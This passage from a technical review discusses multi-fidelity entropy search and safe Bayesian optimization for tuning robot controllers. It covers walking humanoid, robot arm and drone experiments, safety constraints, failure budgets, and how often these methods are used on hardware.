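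The settings also differed from those for the cart-pole. Rodriguez and colleagues rated an experiment at only five times the effort of a simulation, compared with 30 times for the cart-pole. But in their two-parameter test, the simulator accounted for about 59% of the prior variance in the real cost, compared with 4% for the cart-pole. They expected typical costs of about 53 in simulation and 16 on the robot, so the model had to correct a large offset.

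With two parameters, the search ran 106 simulations and 20 real walks and reached a cost of 9.3. A random search with up to 25 real walks reached 11.04. The cost was 13.77 for parameters that experts had tuned by hand, which a winning team had used at the 2017 RoboCup robot football competition. With four parameters, the search ran 271 simulations and 30 real walks. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the result with 15 walks for each set of parameters. The parameters from the search had an average cost of 10.38, about 36% lower than the experts' 16.28. The difference rose to 53% when they left out the penalty for large values, so the penalty did not produce the advantage.

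The robot never fell during either search, while the random search caused one fall. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the simulations, which had already ruled out parameters that made the simulated robot fall. One fall is too few to compare the methods' safety, but the explanation fits what happened early in the cart-pole run, when simulations also identified the unstable regions.

This test shows that MF-ES can improve on expert tuning of a complicated robot. It is weaker evidence of how much the simulator contributed, because there was only one search for each set of parameters and no search with ES alone. By the study's effort values, the 106 simulations in the first test were equivalent to about 21 real walks, more than the 20 the robot performed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the method had difficulty with larger numbers of parameters and suggest searching in a reduced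 space.

### A robot arm with 24 parameters

He, von Rohr, Trimpe (a co-author of the 2017 paper) and colleagues took a different approach to this limitation in *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024). They kept the kernel that links simulations and experiments but did not search the whole range for the best setting, which becomes impractical with many parameters. Their method instead starts from one setting and improves it in small steps.

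For each step, the Gaussian process estimates the slope of the cost around the current setting. New trials serve to make that estimate more certain. The method takes a step of length $\eta$ only if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(g > \tfrac{1}{2}L\eta\right) \geq \alpha$$

where $g$ is the real system's slope along the proposed direction and $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change. The step lowers the cost by at least $\eta g - \tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2$, so the condition means that the step is an improvement with probability of at least $\alpha$, provided the model is right. In the robot test, $\alpha$ was 0.95.

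He and colleagues also dropped the ratio of information to effort. Their method begins every step in the simulator and switches to the robot once further simulations add too little information about the slope. The user no longer has to specify the effort of each source but has to choose the threshold for switching. The method also assumes that simulations take no effort.

In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to balance a pole while tracing a figure of eight with the pole's tip. An LQR controller with fixed gains kept the pole upright. The search started from a pole held still at the centre and tuned 24 parameters for additional arm movements. Each trial lasted 20 seconds. He and colleagues ran the search five times with the simulator and five times without it. The table shows the average number of real trials needed to achieve a given share of the possible improvement. The last column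 is calculated from the other two.

| Share of improvement | Without simulator | With simulator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 26 | 71% |
| 80% | 132 | 58 | 56% |
| 90% | 175 | 117 | 33% |

At the 80% level, the simulator saved 74 trials, or about 25 minutes of robot time. This was a much larger saving than on the cart-pole, where ES needed so few experiments that the simulator could save little. The benefit shrank as performance improved. After about eight steps, the search used the simulator much less, which He and colleagues attribute to slopes too shallow for simulations to resolve. Going from 80% to 90% took 59 real trials with the simulator and 43 without it, so the whole saving came from the earlier part of the search.

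The method still depends on good settings for the kernel, which He and colleagues chose by hand. In synthetic tests where the correct settings were known, it clearly outperformed the alternatives in high dimensions. Its lead was smaller in simulated robot tasks, which they attribute to inaccurate settings.

Unlike the cart-pole study, this one included a search that used only the simulator. After 200 simulated trials, its best result performed markedly worse on the real arm than the results of learning on the robot. But 200 trials is a small number when the method treats simulation as using no resources, and a longer search might have done better. He and colleagues also did not try continuing on the robot from the simulator's best result, the two-stage order that Zhao and colleagues later kept for their car. Their test therefore shows a large benefit from having a simulator but does not measure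 how much of that benefit came from returning to the simulator after each step.

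## Fewer real trials and safer real trials

Running fewer trials on a robot and making each trial safe are different aims, since a search with only two experiments can still break the robot in the first one. MF-ES is designed to reduce the number of real trials. It also avoids some failures, but it does not limit the risk of an individual trial.

### How MF-ES avoids some failures

Simulations can show that a controller is unstable before the robot tries it, as they did early in the cart-pole run. The pessimistic prior also makes the best guess unlikely to come from an unexplored region. Marco and colleagues point to the region around $\theta = (-2, 4)$, where the search had evaluated nothing and the predicted cost stayed close to that of a failure.

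The protection during the search is weaker. A failed simulation returns a cost of 0.04, which matches the model's prediction for the simulator. The predicted real cost at that setting therefore stays at 0.06 and becomes hardly any more certain. The estimated chance of a real cost below 0.03 drops only from 6.7% to 6.3%. Since a failed simulation hardly counts against a setting on its own, the search avoids that setting mainly because successful simulations elsewhere make other settings look better.

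Entropy search can also favour a risky controller, since it chooses trials for the information they provide, regardless of how badly the trial might go. The cart-pole system switched back to the nominal controller only after a failure, which does not help a robot that has already fallen over. "Virtual vs. Real" reports how many experiments each method ran but not how many became unstable, so its comparison does not measure safety.

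*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists two kinds of guarantee for controller tuning with Bayesian optimization: properties that come from the controller's structure, and safe tuning under constraints. The cart-pole study had only the first kind. Its LQR design guarantees stability for the linear model, but the real machine can still become unstable.

Marco-Valle reports that tuning the robot arm and the squatting humanoid in the earlier tests produced many aggressive controllers, and that an operator then had to press the emergency button. The interrupted trials gave little or no usable data, and the search could not continue until the robot was running again. Those tests used no simulator, so they do not show how many of the stops MF-ES would have prevented.

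### Raising the effort of an experiment

A user might try to make MF-ES more careful by including possible damage in the effort of an experiment, for example by raising it from 30 to 300. Suppose the search is considering two experiments, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 0.60 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 1% |
| Score with an effort of 30 | 0.0200 | 0.0167 |
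| Score with an effort of 300 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |
| Score with an effort of 30 + 270 × chance of failure | 0.0036 | 0.0153 |

Raising the effort of an experiment from 30 to 300 divides both scores by ten, so A beats B either way. The change only affects the choice between experiments and simulations. To be chosen over A, a one-second simulation must provide more than 0.020 bits when the effort is 30, but only more than 0.002 bits when it is 300. The search will therefore run more simulations first at the higher effort. Those may change its estimate of A, but if A remains the most informative experiment, the robot will eventually run it.

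The additional simulations also take longer than their effort values would imply. Marco-Valle warns that the search may run for a long time without a physical experiment if the effort value for simulations is several orders of magnitude lower than for experiments. His Matlab program takes about 30 seconds to choose each evaluation, so 100 extra one-second simulations would add about 52 minutes. He suggests adjusting the effort values to control the total duration, regardless of their natural values. But an effort value chosen to shorten the search can no longer represent the risk of damage.

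In the last row of the table, the effort rises with the chance of failure, and B is now chosen by a wide margin. The 2016 method of Poloczek and colleagues would allow such an effort, but someone would have to estimate the chance of failure. Even then, the rule only penalizes the risk of failure. A would be chosen again if it offered more than about 2.5 bits, whereas a safety limit would have to exclude A no matter how much information it offered.

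### Testing only settings believed safe

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, who also co-wrote "Virtual vs. Real", developed such a limit. It extended SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. The journal version appeared in 2023. A revised version lists the cart-pole study among several applications of Bayesian optimization and states that none of them "explicitly considers safety as a requirement".

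SafeOpt defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues separate safety from performance and allow any number of safety constraints, each with a margin $g_i(\theta)$ that must not fall below zero. For a robot near an obstacle, the margin could be the smallest distance between them during the trial. A Gaussian process predicts each margin from earlier trials. The user also has to supply at least one setting known to be safe. This setting may perform poorly, and it can often come from a simulation.

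In the version they used on hardware, the search may test a new setting only if

$$\mu_i(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma_i(\theta) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the predicted margin and its standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Take $\beta = 2$ and a setting with a predicted margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its lower bound is 0.1, so the robot may test it. Another setting has a larger predicted margin, 0.4, but a standard deviation of 0.3. Its lower bound is −0.2, so it is off limits. If a trial of the first setting changes the prediction for the second to 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the bound rises to 0.05 and the second setting becomes available.

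The search narrows the permitted settings to those that could be the best and those whose tests could show that more settings are safe. It then tests the most uncertain of these, and the safe region grows outwards from the starting point. The search may never reach a better region on the far side of an unsafe one, so the method guarantees only the best setting it can reach safely.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone. In the first task, the drone had to move one metre to the side, and the search tuned two gains over a range that included settings certain to cause a crash. The only constraint was that performance must not fall well below that of the starting controller, which was poor but stable. In 30 five-second experiments, the search tested no unsafe settings and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. The first few trials stayed close to the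 starting point to find which nearby settings were safe, so safety can take extra trials.

The second task used a nonlinear controller and measured performance by the tracking error. With performance again as the only constraint, the search moved towards aggressive settings that amplified sensor noise, and the researchers stopped the run after a serious crash. The method protects only against dangers that are specified as constraints, so they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity. The search then stayed within the limits.

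In the last test, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre, under limits on tracking error and angular velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues included the flying speed in the model, so trials at 1 m/s also provided information about faster flight. This let them raise the speed safely to 1.8 m/s, beyond which the drone would have exceeded the limit on tracking error.

These demonstrations show that the method can work on real hardware, but they do not establish how often it fails. If the trials were independent, 30 without a failure would still allow a true failure rate of almost 10% per trial (95% upper bound).

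### What the safety guarantee depends on

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every trial in the search will satisfy every constraint. The proof uses a $\beta$ that changes with the number of trials:

$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ describes the measurement noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that the earlier measurements could have provided about the unknown functions. $B$ is an upper limit on how irregular those functions are, as measured by the chosen kernel. The guarantee requires a safe starting point, a suitable kernel, and correct values for the noise and $B$. Proving that the search will also find the best safely reachable setting requires a limit on how quickly the functions can change.

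Engineers rarely know $B$ for a real robot, and the formula can give a $\beta$ too cautious to be useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 for the first drone task and explain that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure per trial instead of over the whole search. With $\beta = 2$, if the model is correct, a trial exactly on the boundary of the permitted region has a 2.3% chance of violating a single constraint. Over 30 independent trials on the boundary, the chance of at least one violation is about 50%, or 4% with $\beta = 3$. Trials well inside the boundary carry much less risk.

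According to Stenger and colleagues, most practical applications use a fixed $\beta$, such as 2 or 3. They write that such choices often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, although the search may still be cautious enough to be useful. A larger $\beta$ also does not correct for a badly wrong kernel. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study of autonomous racing by Wischnewski and colleagues, which reported safety violations caused by incorrect Gaussian process settings.

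Re-estimating those settings during the search is risky too, since the new bounds may no longer contain the true function. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fixed the settings in advance, as many later researchers have done. Stenger and colleagues object that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function. They also describe a newer method that needs bounded noise and a known limit on how quickly the function can change. They suggest a simulator as one way to estimate that limit, so simulation could help a safe search even if the search doesn't use it as an information source.

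### Allowing a few failures

Some failures are acceptable. Marco-Valle gives the example of an industrial drill, where it may be worth breaking a few bits to find a way to drill faster. Chapter 6 of his thesis presents a method for such cases. The user sets a maximum number of failures and a maximum number of trials, and the method does not need a safe starting point.

The method adjusts the probability of success it requires from the next trial. This requirement starts at 10%, falls gradually towards 1% while trials succeed, and rises after each failure. The rise is larger when fewer allowed failures remain. By Marco-Valle's formula, a failure raises the requirement from 10% to 19% if it leaves eight allowed failures and 80 trials, and to 68% if it leaves two allowed failures and 20 trials. While the requirement is at or below 50%, the search may leave the known safe areas and treats the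 chance of success as only one factor in its choice. Once no allowed failures remain, the method requires a 99% probability of success.

He tested the method on a standard mathematical problem with six parameters, allowing 10 failures in 100 trials. Over 50 runs, its best result was on average 0.09 above the true minimum, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for two existing methods. The results varied widely between runs, and the existing methods could not ration failures, so they stopped once they had failed 10 times. The new method also found better controllers for a simulated cart-pole with four parameters and a limit of 15 failures. He did not test it on a real robot.

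A related problem is what the model should learn from a failure. A trial that ends early may give no meaningful cost, a situation Stenger and colleagues call a crash constraint. Assigning failures a fixed penalty, as in the cart-pole study, is simple, but a badly chosen penalty creates a sudden jump in cost between working and failing controllers, which a Gaussian process handles poorly. One alternative is to use a pessimistic prediction from the model as the failed trial's cost. Another is to use a model that learns both whether a controller will work and how well, which Marco and others published in 2021 and used on a four-legged robot. These approaches can steer a search away from failures but still allow them to happen.

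### Simulation data in a safe search

Simulations would help a safe search most if they could show that an untested setting is safe, but with the cart-pole model they hardly ever could. Suppose that, as a stand-in for stability, the real cost must be below 0.06. After a simulation, the model predicts a real cost equal to the simulated cost plus 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.0196. With $\beta = 2$, the upper bound is the simulated cost plus 0.059, so a setting would qualify only if its simulated cost were below 0.001. The final controller in the example run had a real cost of 0.0194, about twenty times that limit.

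A simulator error that is the same for all controller settings doesn't change which setting has the lowest cost, but it does affect safety, which depends on the actual size of the cost. Simulations can reduce uncertainty about the real cost more when the model assumes a more accurate simulator. With the model settings for the walking humanoid, one simulation would reduce the standard deviation of the real cost by about 36%, compared with 2% for the cart-pole. But if the simulator is less accurate than assumed, the bounds on the real cost will be too narrow and the search may classify unsafe controller settings as safe.

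In 2024, Lübsen and colleagues combined safety with data from several sources. Stenger and colleagues describe this method as safe multi-task Bayesian optimization, in which knowledge from one task helps with another, and note that it could also count as safe multi-fidelity optimization. If one of the tasks is a simulation, any guarantee for the robot also depends on how well the model describes the relation between the simulation and the robot.

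### Use on hardware

Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used Bayesian optimization without any extension. Another 16 used safe exploration and five used crash constraints, with some studies counted in more than one group. Safe exploration was most common on industrial machines, where five of 11 studies used it, compared with two of 28 on robot locomotion.

Multi-fidelity methods are even rarer. The review labels four of the eight studies in its mixed group of variants as multi-fidelity: the cart-pole study, He and colleagues' work on a pole-balancing robot arm, a study of motor systems and one of a soft four-legged robot. None of these four is among the 16 studies with safe exploration.
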